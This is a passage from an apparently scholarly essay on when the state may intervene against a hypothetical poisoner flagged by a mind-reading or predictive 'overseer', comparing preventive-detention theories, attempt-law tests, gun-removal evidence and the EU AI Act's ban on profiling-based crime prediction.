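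The swap also preserves what Smilansky calls the window of moral opportunity, since the man can refrain until the moment he pours. If he throws the sugar away thinking it is poison, he deserves credit for his own decision. If he pours it, he has shown that he was willing to kill, and an English court can convict him of attempted murder even though sugar could not have killed anyone. As with Rich's impossibility structures, pouring would be weaker evidence of that willingness if everyone knew that the overseer replaced poisons.

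Changing his mind has some advantages over this. The man stays out of prison, and Savulescu and Persson think it better for a would-be murderer to change his mind than to serve a life sentence after killing someone. His partner also never finds out about the plan. Young observes that a person who knew about the God Machine might feel no more fear during an attempt on his life than on a rollercoaster, but he would still learn that someone he knew wanted to murder him. And a man whose poison has failed may still want his partner dead, so the overseer would have to stop every further attempt.

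Talking the poisoner out of the plan could avoid both the prison sentence and the forced change to his mind. Sparrow, drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, argues that moral education treats the learner as an equal, because the teacher must be ready to give reasons and may be persuaded by the learner's replies. He argues that a biomedical change treats the learner as an object, even if it leaves the brain in exactly the same state as education would. If the overseer telephoned the poisoner on Wednesday, he could argue or hang up, but this would be little protection if the overseer were so persuasive that nobody ever did either.

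## What may be done to a person who is not yet guilty

Suppose the overseer telephones the poisoner on Wednesday and he hangs up. He has the poison but has not begun to use it. If Mendlow is right, the state may not punish him for his decision, so anyone who wants to stop him now needs some other justification.

### The gap between crime and commitment

The state usually locks up dangerous people on one of two grounds. It imprisons people who have committed crimes because they deserve it, and it confines some people with serious mental illnesses in hospital because they are not responsible for what they might do. The American legal scholar Stephen Morse calls this "desert/disease jurisprudence". A sane person who is likely to kill but has committed no crime falls under neither ground, so the state has no general power to hold him.

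Michael Corrado's *Presumed Dangerous* states the division as two principles. The state may control crime by responsible people, however dangerous, only by punishing them or threatening to. It may use preventive detention only on people who are dangerous because they lack responsibility. The US Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), which concerned a man found not guilty by reason of insanity. The Court ruled that Louisiana could not keep him in a hospital once he was no longer ill, even though the hospital still thought him dangerous.

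American law sometimes lets the state detain people to prevent future harm. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court let Kansas confine a man who had already served his sentence for child molestation, on the ground that he could not control his behaviour. Courts may also hold some dangerous defendants before trial. *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice* (Klein and Wittes, 2011) disputes the common belief that preventive detention is foreign to American law, citing wartime, emergency, immigration and public-health powers that legislatures created to prevent grave public harms. Such powers might cover someone planning to release a pathogen, but they would not cover an ordinary man with a grudge.

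In *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, Ferzan (2011) argues that the gap distorts both criminal law and civil commitment. To imprison dangerous people, legislators create offences of preparation that deserve little or no punishment. The Supreme Court has also failed to find a principled difference between ordinary criminals and the sexual predators whom states may confine as mentally ill. Morse opposes stretching either criminal law or civil commitment, while Ferzan would rather fill the gap openly.

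### Ferzan's comparison with self-defence

If the poisoner ran at his partner with a knife, the partner could use force to stop him, as defense rather than punishment. By attacking, the poisoner has lost the right to complain about the force needed to stop him, and philosophers describe him as liable to defensive force. This liability ends before he stops deserving punishment. If the knife breaks and he can do no more harm, the partner has to stop hitting him, although a court may still send him to prison.

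Ferzan extends this idea to the period before an attack. A person who culpably begins a course of criminal conduct becomes liable to "preventive interference", meaning the state may stop him even if he deserves little or no punishment. He must have a criminal intention and have started to act on it. Buying poison to use on his partner would probably be enough, but merely deciding to buy it would not.

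This fits her view, in *Crime and Culpability*, that nobody deserves punishment until he unleashes a risk he can no longer control. The purchase only has to show enough fault to give the state a right to stop the buyer.

A bare disposition does not justify force, because a man with a violent temper has not yet chosen or started anything. A stranger who learns that this man would probably attack anyone who insulted him may keep away from him but may not hit him first. Even an accurate forecast that the man is dangerous would not change this, because on Ferzan's theory he loses his protection only through something he does.

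Her theory is therefore better suited to an overseer that reads intentions than to one that only makes forecasts. Mayson notes in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) that Ferzan has argued that the state should have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt the facts that make someone liable. An overseer might never be able to prove to that standard that the man will pour the poison on Thursday. But it might prove what he has decided and bought, which are the facts that make him liable. The forecast then helps to settle only how much interference is necessary.

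The conduct requirement is harder to defend when the intention is certain. Suppose a man already has rat poison in his garage, decides on Monday to poison his partner with it, and has nothing more to do until Thursday. His partner is in as much danger as if he had just bought the poison, yet the state would have no right to interfere with him until he fetched it. A reliable overseer would not need the conduct as evidence, so the best reason for requiring it is that he has the strongest claim to be left alone while his decision is still only in his mind, even though his partner bears the risk until he acts.

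### Whether stopping people differs from punishing them

Ferzan treats stopping someone as a separate practice from punishing him. In *Lifting the Cloak: Preventive Detention as Punishment* (2011), Husak argues that critics will struggle to find a serious principled objection to preventive detention that does not also count against punishment by the state. For example, preventive detention will catch some people who would never have hurt anyone, but courts also convict some innocent people, and few critics want to close the prisons. Husak concludes that suitably modified forms of preventive detention are defensible, though he says that many of his claims about punishment are highly controversial and that he does not fully defend them in the paper.

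If he is right, the state may not need Ferzan's separate kind of liability. But the comparison with wrongful convictions is not exact, because a court that convicts an innocent person has failed by its own standard. Even if it worked perfectly, a system that detained everyone with a 30 per cent chance of killing would hold mostly people who would not have killed.

The legal scholar Paul Robinson approves of trying to prevent future crimes but wants to keep prevention out of the criminal courts. He argues that using criminal justice for prevention perverts the process, makes it less effective at controlling crime in the long run, and creates a costly and ineffective system of preventive detention.

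Alec Walen's *A punitive precondition for preventive detention* (2011) defends long-term preventive detention for people with criminal convictions. Walen argues that a convicted person can lose a status that otherwise protects him from such detention. The poisoner has no convictions, so this argument doesn't justify detaining him, however sure the overseer is.

### Matching the restraint to the danger

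In *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003), Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, considers four objections to preventive detention: that predictions are unreliable, that detention is punishment in disguise, that it gives officials too much discretion and that it dehumanises people. He thinks these objections justify strict limits on the state's power to detain, but not a complete ban.

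Slobogin's central limit is proportionality to risk. The longer and harsher the intervention, the more probable and serious the harm that the government must prove. American law already works roughly like this. A police officer needs only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, but a state needs clear and convincing evidence for a long-term commitment to hospital. In *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011), Slobogin adds that the state must choose the least drastic means that will work. Under that rule, the police may not lock up someone who plans to poison their partner if taking away the poison would protect the partner.

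Even when a prediction is highly accurate, he also requires that a person have committed a crime, or done something that makes one imminent, before the state detains them. Many predictors of violence, such as age and sex, are beyond a person's control, and others, such as poverty, are hard to escape. If the state could detain people for these alone, even law-abiding people would feel pressure to avoid any innocent situation that statistics linked to crime. The poisoner's purchase might not meet this test, since most people who buy rat poison want to kill rats.

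Outside the criminal justice system, Slobogin would allow detention only of people who are not deterred by the prospect of serious punishment. If fear of prison led the poisoner to pick a poison that imitates a heart attack, he is deterrable, and the criminal law should deal with him. The overseer might be able to stop him just by telling him that it knows his plan.

Mayson asks whether it should matter who poses the risk. She imagines a state that runs its statistical software on everyone who visits the Department of Motor Vehicles and detains those with at least a 16 per cent chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would object strongly to this. But Florida's software gives the same chance of rearrest for the defendants it classes as high-risk. The bail reform movement generally accepts that courts may detain dangerous defendants before trial.

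She argues that an accusation cannot justify this difference. Fewer than 70 per cent of felony arrests in the United States lead to conviction, and a state that restrains defendants because they are probably guilty is treating them as guilty before trial. The fact that defendants are already in custody adds little justification, because she estimates that arresting someone who was free would add at most about $900 to a detention that costs $40,300. Her "parity principle" is that the state may restrain a defendant as dangerous only if it could do the same to anyone else who posed an equal risk.

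The principle does not specify what that risk is, and it could lead to more detention or to less. Mayson believes that some level of risk can justify detaining a responsible person. If so, an overseer that could measure everyone's risk would have no reason to consider only people with criminal records. Ferzan can answer that proof of what the poisoner has planned and bought distinguishes him from an equally dangerous man with a bad temper, whereas an untested accusation does not distinguish a defendant from other people.

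### Nozick's demand for compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that people who make themselves safer by restricting someone else must compensate that person for the disadvantage. If they forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, for example, they should pay for the taxis he then has to take. Most such drivers would never have hit anyone, and the public should not get its safety at their expense.

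Nozick applies his principle of compensation to people whom the state restrains because they are likely to commit crimes. He suggests that the public might have to provide a pleasant place for them, fenced and guarded but with resort hotels and recreation. If the public will not pay for this, it must not restrain them. The requirement would also make officials consider the harm that restraint does, which they can otherwise ignore because few voters care about the people restrained.

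He treats plans differently. Others may not forbid an act that is harmless unless the person later makes a further decision to do wrong, except when the act is a planned step toward that wrong. Nobody may stop a man from buying rat poison just because he might one day decide to use it on his partner. The poisoner's purchase is part of his plan, so others may stop him, presumably without paying him.

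Slobogin reports that several scholars support paying people whom the state detains preventively, while Richard Lippke considers this politically infeasible and unlikely to improve their conditions much. Slobogin prefers to offer treatment, which he regards as a form of compensation because it may shorten the detention. But treatment is poor compensation for someone wrongly judged dangerous, such as a man with only a revenge fantasy, because it addresses a danger he did not pose.

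### Five responses to the poisoner

The overseer's main options, from the least to the most intrusive, are as follows:

1. **Offering help.** Someone offers the man counselling or a mediator for the quarrel. He can refuse, and he loses only some privacy.
2. **Warning him.** An officer tells him what the overseer knows and what the penalty for murder is. He keeps all his lawful options, but he now knows that somebody is watching him.
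3. **Warning the target.** The partner learns of the plan and stays away from the bar. The man may lose the partnership and his reputation, and an apology would not restore either if the flag was wrong.
4. **Removing the means.** The police take the poison or bar him from buying more. If he really has rats, he also loses a lawful use of it.
5. **Restraining him.** A court orders him to keep away from his partner or wear an electronic tag, or the police lock him up.

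The first two need little justification at any stage beyond whatever justified reading the man's mind. Warning the target does not require the man to be liable to anything, because the partner has his own claim to know, but it does require that the man have a plan. A warning that the man has a bad temper would harm him and give the partner little useful information.

The theories differ mainly on the last two responses. None of these writers discusses the poisoner, so the table shows the strongest response that each writer's principles would probably allow.

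| Stage | Ferzan | Slobogin | Nozick | Mayson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent temper, no plan | Warning him | Warning him | Restraint, with full compensation | Restraint, if the risk is high enough |
| Decision to kill | Warning the target | Warning the target | Restraint, with full compensation | Restraint, if the risk is high enough |
| Buying the poison | Removing it, or restraint if nothing less would work | Warning the target, unless the purchase is a crime or makes one imminent | Removing it, probably without compensation | Restraint, if the risk is high enough |
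| Pouring the poison | Force to stop him | Force to stop him | Force to stop him | Force to stop him |

Ferzan and Nozick would therefore let the police empty the garage on Wednesday, but Slobogin might not. This disagreement matters most when a harm would happen too quickly for even a fast overseer to intercept it.

### Help and warnings in practice

In a randomised trial called READI Chicago, Monica Bhatt and colleagues studied 2,456 men whom an algorithm, outreach workers or prison staff had identified as being at high risk of violence. The programme offered a random half of them an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy, and 55 per cent of those men started it. After 20 months, the study's main measure of serious violence showed no statistically significant change. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 per cent, but after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes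 they had tested, this could have been chance. An offer of help like this may work, and a man who refuses it is no worse off, but an overseer could not count on it to save the partner.

The Chicago police kept what Mayson calls a highly controversial "heat list" of people to target with special surveillance, threats and incentives. Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation compared 426 people on an early version with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers thought officers might have used the list to find suspects after shootings. If nobody decides in advance what the police should do with a list meant for prevention, they can end up using it this way.

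In *Tarasoff*, the Californian case about a therapist's duty to protect a patient's intended victim, a psychologist told the campus police that his patient, Prosenjit Poddar, was dangerous. Officers briefly detained Poddar but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her parents, and he killed her in October 1969. The court first ruled in 1974 that therapists had a duty to warn. In 1976 it replaced this with a broader duty to protect, which a therapist might meet by warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

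Other states followed with their own laws, some requiring therapists to give a warning and others only permitting it. The economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide in states before and after they changed their laws, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The study cannot show which of these happened, and other changes in the same states could account for some of the increase.

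An overseer that read minds directly would not need people to be willing to talk. One that relied on conversations would, so it would have the same problem as the therapists. People who stopped talking to it would also lose whatever help the conversations had given them.

### Taking guns from people judged dangerous

Extreme risk protection orders are the closest existing practice to removing the poison. More than 20 American states allow a court to take guns from someone it considers dangerous, even if that person has no conviction or mental illness. These laws already fill part of the gap that Ferzan describes.

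The best evidence concerns suicide. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues studied 762 people from whom the police in Connecticut removed guns between 1999 and 2013. They matched the names to death records and found 21 suicides, most by methods other than guns. Most people survive suicide attempts that do not involve a gun, so the researchers could use the deaths to estimate how many people had attempted suicide and how many more would have died if they had kept their guns. They concluded that the police prevented about one suicide for every 10 to 20 removals. A later study of more than 4,500 gun removal orders in four states found a similar figure, about one for every 17.

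By these estimates, at least nine in ten of the people whose guns were taken would not have killed themselves with them during the study. Many people would still accept taking the guns, because the loss is temporary and the life it might save is the owner's own. It is harder to justify taking something from one person to protect another, and harder still to justify taking his liberty.

There is much less evidence about violence against others. April Zeoli and colleagues examined 6,787 cases in six states and found that about a tenth involved a threat to kill at least three people. Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 Californian cases in which someone had threatened a mass shooting. None of the shootings had taken place by August 2019, but the researchers acknowledged that nobody could know whether they would have happened without the orders. Veronica Pear and colleagues compared San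 Diego County, which used the orders heavily, with a statistical combination of similar counties and found no measurable fall in gun violence. The orders may still have worked, since a few hundred of them could prevent several killings without visibly changing the rate in a county of more than three million people.

The suicide estimates may not apply to the poisoner. A person in a suicidal crisis who loses access to his gun often survives because the other methods are less deadly and the crisis passes. The poisoner has been planning for days and could buy more poison or push his victim down a staircase instead. Taking away his poison would work best if his resolve was already weakening, and an overseer might be able to tell whether it was.

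### What the state owes someone it stopped by mistake

A flag could be mistaken in different ways. The overseer might have taken the man's fantasy about killing someone for a plan. Or the man might have had a real plan and bought the poison, but been about to give up. On Ferzan's theory, only the man with the fantasy has been wronged. The other made himself liable to be stopped when he bought the poison, so he cannot complain that the police did not wait for him to change his mind, although he could complain if they used more force than they needed.

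A person must be told that he has been flagged, because he cannot contest a flag he does not know about. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US government's No Fly List. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She sued, but the government relied heavily on secrecy, and a judge did not order it to correct her records until 2014. If an overseer suspected a man of planning a murder and secretly replaced his poison with sugar, it would spare him any disgrace if he were innocent, but leave him no way to find out that it had misjudged him.

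Officials cannot always give notice first, since the poisoner might act before the hearing. The gun laws therefore let a judge make a short emergency order in the owner's absence. The owner then gets a hearing, usually within two or three weeks, where the judge can end the order or extend it, commonly for up to a year.

The hearing would serve little purpose if the judge always accepted the overseer's figure. Under Ferzan's theory, the man could at least dispute particular facts, such as whether there was any poison behind the paint tins and why he had bought it. Slobogin proposes requiring the government to rely on statistical estimates or past antisocial conduct, while letting the person answer with a clinician's assessment of him as an individual, even if its reliability is harder to demonstrate. Legislators would have to decide whether to admit a reading of someone's intention as evidence,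 since it is neither a statistical estimate nor past conduct.

Slobogin also wants regular reviews in which the person has a voice and the executive does not dominate. Such reviews matter more for preventive restraint than for a prison sentence, because the reason for the restraint can suddenly disappear. If the man forgives his partner in the second week, the state no longer has grounds to hold him. The overseer that flagged him would probably detect the change first, so its designers should require it to report evidence in his favour as promptly as evidence against him.

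Compensation is harder to arrange. Germany pays people 75 euros for each day they spend in custody on a charge that ends in acquittal, and also covers their financial losses. The acquittal is a clear trigger for payment, but no equivalent event occurs for someone the police stopped before he did anything. If he had to prove that he would never have killed his partner, the state would almost never pay.

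Nozick's rule avoids this difficulty by paying people whether or not the forecast about them was right. But it could mean paying a man for his weeks in custody even though he had a real plan to kill and just hadn't acted on it yet. A compromise would be to pay each person unless the state proves, to Ferzan's standard, that the person intended the crime and had begun to carry it out. The man with the fantasy would then receive something without having to prove that he never intended the crime, and the police would have a financial reason to try cheaper responses first, such as getting the partner out of the bar.

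## Where the trigger for intervention could lie

Getting the partner out of the bar and locking the poisoner up both interfere with someone before anything has happened, and how defensible each is depends on when it is done. The trigger threshold is the point at which a given intervention becomes permissible. It depends on how far the man's plan has progressed and on how probable and grave the harm is. Courts have argued for more than a century about how far a plan must go, but they have rarely put a number on the probability.

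### How far the plan must have gone

The law of attempts determines when a court may convict someone who has not completed a crime. It also affects prevention, because police who arrest someone too early may have to release them. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017) compares the tests that American courts have used.

The latest possible trigger is the last act, when the person has done everything he planned to do. In *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901), Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, gives the example of firing a pistol at a man and missing. Everyone agrees this is an attempt, but no Anglo-American jurisdiction requires the last act in every case.

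Under the dangerous proximity test, which also comes largely from Holmes, a court asks whether the person came dangerously close to success. In *Commonwealth v. Kennedy* (1897), Holmes upheld the conviction of a man who had stuck rat poison under the crossbar of another man's moustache cup. He wrote that the purpose of the law is to prevent certain external results, not to punish sins, so an act must come "pretty near" to the result before the law applies. How near depends on the gravity of the crime, the uncertainty of the result and how much people fear it. Holmes thought poison frightening enough for liability to begin earlier than it would for less serious crimes.

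The unequivocality test requires conduct that could have no innocent purpose. In applying it, the court disregards anything the person said or wrote. A confession can still help prove intent, but it cannot turn an ambiguous act into an attempt.

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model laws, proposed a much earlier trigger in its Model Penal Code of 1962. A person is guilty of an attempt once he has taken a "substantial step" towards the crime, if the step strongly corroborates his purpose. Courts using this test look at how much he has already done rather than how much he has left to do, which is the focus of the older proximity tests. Twenty-four American criminal codes now include the substantial-step test.

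The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission illustrates the difference with Ray, a locksmith who decides to rob a safe he once worked on. If he visits the shop to check that the safe is still there and tells a friend his plan, he has probably taken a substantial step, but he has not gone far enough for the older tests. If he then makes a special tool, drives to the shop and gets out of his car, he probably meets the proximity and unequivocality tests too.

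Poisoning shows why courts worry about late triggers. In January 1993 two twelve-year-old girls in Tennessee agreed to poison their teacher and steal her car. The next morning the teacher found them leaning over her desk. A purse containing rat poison lay beside her coffee cup. Drowota (1996), in *State of Tennessee v. Tracie Reeves*, explains why the state supreme court treated this as attempted murder. Under the state's old rule, there would probably have been no attempt until the poison was in the cup. But a poisoner works in secret, and once the poison is in the cup, Drowota writes, "the damage is done". This reason for an early trigger is weaker for an overseer fast enough to stop the victim from drinking.

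| Test | What a court asks | Where the poisoner would probably become guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Last act | Has he done everything he planned? | When he has poured the poison and left the glass for his partner |
| Unequivocal conduct | Could his conduct, without his words, be innocent? | When he tips a labelled packet into the glass, or perhaps never if the powder looks like sugar |
| Dangerous proximity | Is he dangerously close to success? | When he reaches the bar on Thursday with the poison |
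| Substantial step | Has he taken a step that strongly corroborates his purpose? | Perhaps earlier in the week, if he visits the bar to see which bottle his partner drinks from |

Buying the poison might not be enough even under the Model Penal Code, because rat poison has a lawful use. The Tennessee court relied on the girls having no possible lawful reason to bring it to a classroom.

### The chance to back out

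The earlier a court counts conduct as an attempt, the more people it will convict who might have stopped. Many American jurisdictions deal with this by offering a defence of voluntary abandonment, which English law does not have. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Voluntary Abandonment as a Defense to Attempt* (2015), the defence requires a genuine change of heart, so it is not available to someone who stopped because the crime had become harder or he had become more likely to be caught.

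Peaslee's case shows how a defence of abandonment can matter. He had arranged turpentine, wood shavings and a candle in his workshop to burn the building down, and he offered an employee money to light the candle, but the employee refused. The two later drove towards the workshop, but a quarter of a mile away Peaslee said he had changed his mind and turned the horse round. Holmes's court set the conviction aside because the indictment had left out the offer to the employee, but it had no doubt that a jury could have convicted him on a proper charge. With a defence of abandonment, he might have gone free, depending on why he turned round.

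The defence gives a man a reason to stop even after he has gone far enough to be guilty. If the police arrest him before he stops, he can't use it. This is one argument for an overseer to wait, even if the forecast isn't in doubt. Someone who stops by himself may also be less likely to try again than someone the police stopped, though nobody has measured this for murder.

An overseer could make the defence of voluntary abandonment work better, because it could know the motives of people like Peaslee, which courts can only guess at. It could also defeat the defence by accident. Suppose a man planning to poison someone has already taken a substantial step when an officer telephones to say that the overseer knows his plan, and he throws the poison away. He stopped because he was more likely to be caught, so he cannot claim that he abandoned the plan voluntarily. Merely knowing that the overseer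 exists would not defeat the defence, because the Model Penal Code disregards risks that were already apparent when the person began. A legislature that wanted the overseer to warn people would have to promise them that giving up after a warning counts as voluntary.

The possibility that someone will abandon a plan is a better reason to postpone an arrest than to postpone an offer of help. A mediator who calls them leaves them free to change their mind and may give them a reason to.

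### Which tests depend on not seeing intentions

If the overseer could read an intention accurately, some of these tests would lose much of their purpose, most clearly the unequivocality test. It protects people whose conduct looks criminal only in the light of a doubtful confession, so it is of little use when nobody doubts the intention. New Zealand's parliament has already abolished it. In *Justin Ames Johnston v R*, a New Zealand court reasoned that judging a defendant's acts without regard to his intent would bring it back.

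The Model Penal Code requires corroboration for a similar reason. Its drafters knew that an earlier trigger would catch more innocent people, and they wanted to reduce that risk. An overseer that was never wrong would not need this safeguard, but corroboration would still be useful as a test, because the public could not know the overseer was never wrong unless somebody checked.

Proximity is partly a matter of evidence too. In Peaslee's case, Holmes said that when preparation comes very near to the act, the intention to finish "renders the crime so probable" that the law may punish it. With a strong enough reading of the man's intention, an overseer might already find the crime equally probable on Monday. Some courts have also asked whether the person had gone so far that he was unlikely to stop of his own accord. Judges usually decide this by what happens in the ordinary course of events,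 whereas an overseer could assess the particular man. If his resolve were exceptional, the overseer might conclude even before he left his house that he was unlikely to stop.

Oxford University Press (2018), in an update to a criminal-law textbook, quotes a New Zealand judgment holding that a merely preparatory act is not an attempt, however clear the intention. Knowing the plan only helps the court decide more confidently whether an act was preparatory.

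So part of the demand for closeness would remain even if the overseer knew everything in a person's mind. Someone who has several steps left can still decide not to take them, and a perfect reading of his mind today does not reveal a decision he has yet to make. Holmes's point about external results also still holds, since the partner is no worse off on Monday night than he was on Monday morning. The last-act test marks the moment when the man loses control of the outcome, which is when Alexander and Ferzan consider him culpable, so it has little to do with evidence.

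If a court moved the trigger for intervention earlier because the overseer could see intentions, but ignored the overseer's speed, it would be using only half of what the overseer could do.

### How probable and how grave the harm must be

The simplest way to set a probability is to compare what an intervention costs with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the man does the harm if nobody intervenes, *H* the size of that harm, *e* the chance that the intervention works, and *C* its cost to the person stopped. The intervention prevents an expected harm of *peH*. It costs *C* whether or not he would have acted. It therefore does more good than harm when *peH* > *C*, which is the same as

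*p* > *C* / (*eH*).

Suppose a murder counts as 20,000 units of harm and a year of detention as 1,000, so one murder is as bad as twenty years of detention.

| Intervention | Cost *C* | Chance of working *e* | Pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning him | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05% |
| Blocking the purchase | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Detaining him for a year | 1,000 | 1 | 5% |

The weights are invented, but any plausible ones would give low thresholds, because death is much worse than most things the police can do to people. If a murder counted twice as heavily, every figure in the last column would halve.

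The formula compares each intervention with doing nothing, which makes harsh measures look better than they are. If the police can block the purchase, detention should be judged by what it adds to that. It prevents the half of the expected harm that blocking does not, or 10,000*p*, at an extra cost of 990, so it is the better choice only when *p* is above 9.9 per cent.

A reliable interceptor makes a much bigger difference. Suppose a machine in the bar would stop all but one in a thousand attempts. The expected harm of waiting is then 20*p* instead of 20,000*p*. A warning is worthwhile only if *p* is above 50 per cent, and detaining the man or blocking his purchase is not worthwhile even if he is certain to pour the poison. These figures leave out the cost of the machinery and any fright the partner gets, but they show that much of the arithmetical case for acting early depends on having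 no reliable way to stop the attempt itself.

For catastrophes, by contrast, the arithmetic favors detention even when the risk is tiny. If each death counts as 20,000 units, the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation come to 24 trillion. Detaining a person for a year would then be justified if he had more than one chance in 24 billion of causing them. There are only about eight billion people, and nobody could show that any of them was below that threshold. The calculation wouldn't justify detaining the whole world, because the harm from detaining more people would rise steeply once too few were left to grow food. But long before that point, it would justify detaining enormous numbers of people who were no danger to anyone.

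### Why many people want a further limit

Even in the ordinary case, detaining people at a probability of 5 per cent is troubling. Of every twenty people detained, nineteen would have harmed no one, and the twenty together lose twenty years in detention to save one stranger's life.

Criminal courts aim for a much higher threshold. Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally as a rule about probability, this requires a court to be at least 91 per cent sure of guilt. For the formula to give the same threshold for detention, *C* would have to be about 18,200, which would make a year in custody almost as bad as murder, and hardly anyone believes that. People who reject the 5 per cent threshold usually do so because they think that each of the nineteen has a claim not to lose a year for somebody else's safety, and that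 adding up the benefits to others does not answer that claim. Their objection is not usually that the formula undercounts the misery of detention.

The formula also gives the same result for the poisoner and the man with the violent temper if each has a 5 per cent chance of killing someone. Anyone who thinks the poisoner's choices matter has to add a separate condition, as Ferzan does by requiring culpable conduct.

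A limit also has victims. If the police refuse to detain a thousand people who each have a 5 per cent chance of killing, and have no other way to stop them, about fifty people will die. Someone who defends a limit has to accept those deaths, and may reasonably want to make an exception when the harm is catastrophic.

*A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* offers one way to choose a figure without relying on intuition alone. Slobogin's "consistency principle" bases the figure on the levels of danger implicit in existing crimes. A legislature that will not punish an activity carrying a certain risk of death would struggle to defend detaining someone who poses a lower risk. The comparison may also count against existing law, since Slobogin suggests that some offences, including vagrancy and various kinds of possession, may punish people who are not dangerous enough.

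### Four places for the trigger

**A disposition.** The best argument for acting this early is that some killings come with no other warning. The man with the violent temper could go from calm to killing within seconds, with no plan for anyone to read. An overseer with no machine nearby would have only his temper to act on. But he did not choose his temper, and killers are so rare that most people flagged for a temper like his would never kill anyone. A disposition therefore justifies offering him help that he can refuse, but not imposing anything on him.

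The trigger could be a **bare intention**. A person who has decided to kill has made a choice, and sometimes that choice is all there is to detect before the act. A laboratory worker who handles a dangerous pathogen every day does not need to buy anything or go anywhere unusual to release it, so an overseer that waits for signs of preparation may find none.

However, only the overseer can check that the decision exists, and many people would abandon it unprompted. Courts have long refused to convict people for a decision alone. In the Irish case *People (Attorney General) v Thornton*, prosecutors accused a man of trying to obtain a drug to cause a miscarriage. The court held that a jury must understand that a desire to commit a crime, even one followed by an intention, does not amount to an attempt. This rule applies to convictions and does not forbid a warning, but it reflects a reluctance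 to use force against someone who has not acted on his intention. Only a harm that allows no later response seems grave enough to overcome that reluctance.

The trigger could be **an intention plus a first step**. At this point the overseer has evidence it can show other people, such as a packet of poison behind the paint tins, and the man has begun to act on his choice. *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, a section of a criminal-law treatise, describes the Code's premise that someone who acts on a criminal purpose is dangerous enough to justify intervention, even if he is not yet close to completing the crime.

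Almost anything can be a first step once the intention is known. A dissenting justice of the Tennessee Supreme Court complained in 2003 that the court's later decisions had made "any act" a substantial step. An overseer would make this problem worse. If it knew that the man had decided on Monday morning, then drawing cash at lunchtime or looking up the bar's opening hours would count, and the requirement would protect him for only a few hours. It would protect him for longer if the step had to give him a means he lacked before, or had to look suspicious to someone who had not read his mind. Buying the poison gives him a means, but drawing cash neither gives him one nor looks suspicious.

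**The latest safe moment.** The overseer could instead wait until further delay would make the harm harder to stop. This spares everyone who abandons their plan before then, and lets the overseer act on the most evidence it can safely gather. The moment can come at different stages for different harms. It might come while the man is pouring the whisky or, in the pathogen case, as soon as the laboratory worker decides.

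The main objection is that the partner bears the risk of a miscalculation and has not agreed to be bait. The acceptable risk depends on what the police would do instead of waiting. Suppose that half of the people with plans like this one would go through with them, and that a tenth would give up if the police waited one more day. Waiting instead of blocking a purchase saves 10 units for one person in ten, or an average of 1 unit per person. This is worthwhile only if waiting adds less than one in 10,000 to the chance that interception fails, because 0.5 × 0.0001 × 20,000 is also 1. Waiting instead of detaining people saves an average of 100 units per person, so it is worthwhile up to an added risk of one in 100.

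On these figures, the overseer should be a hundred times more willing to wait before detaining someone than before confiscating their poison, so no single trigger can suit both interventions.

### A rule that allows only mild responses early

A graded rule gives each response its own trigger. One version would look like this.

| Response | Earliest trigger | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Offering help | Disposition | He may refuse without penalty |
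| Warning him or his partner | Intention | His resolve has lasted, unless the harm is imminent |
| Taking the poison | A step that gives him the means | He gets a prompt hearing |
| Force or detention | Latest safe moment | Nothing milder would work |

The rule fits Slobogin's principle that the more the state does to a person, the more danger it must first prove. The overseer's most common mistakes would also be its least harmful. The poisoner would get several chances to stop, and would have fewer excuses each time he carried on. For harms that can't be stopped late, the latest safe moment comes early, so the rule permits earlier force without a separate exception for catastrophes.

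Even mild responses do harm in large numbers. Hicks and Ilgen estimate that 8.7 million American adults think about shooting someone in a year. At most about 0.25 per cent of them can go on to kill with a gun. That is above the break-even point for a warning, so under the formula alone an officer would visit all 8.7 million every year. Requiring an intention rather than just a thought would remove most of those visits.

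Early steps can also become reasons for later ones. If the man turns down a mediator, an official may take his refusal as a sign that he is dangerous, in which case the offer has served as an interrogation. The rule would have to forbid the police from counting a refusal against anyone. That would be difficult to enforce, because an officer who knows about the refusal cannot choose to forget it.

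A warning may also backfire. The man might move the killing forward to Wednesday, or switch to a method the overseer is worse at detecting. The overseer should therefore compare a warning with staying silent and ready, since the mildest response is not always the safest. Silence may protect both men better if interception is dependable. Even so, the graded rule is easier to defend than any single trigger, because it can treat a telephone call differently from imprisonment.

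### Europe's ban on prediction from profiles alone

The European Union has already closed off part of the earliest trigger. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act forbids some systems that predict individual offending. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
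2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
3. It does so solely by profiling him or by assessing his personality traits and characteristics.

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as reliability or likely behaviour. The traits and characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The guidelines give an example of a forbidden system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status. They describe another system as likely to be forbidden because it scores children partly on the risk levels of their siblings and friends.

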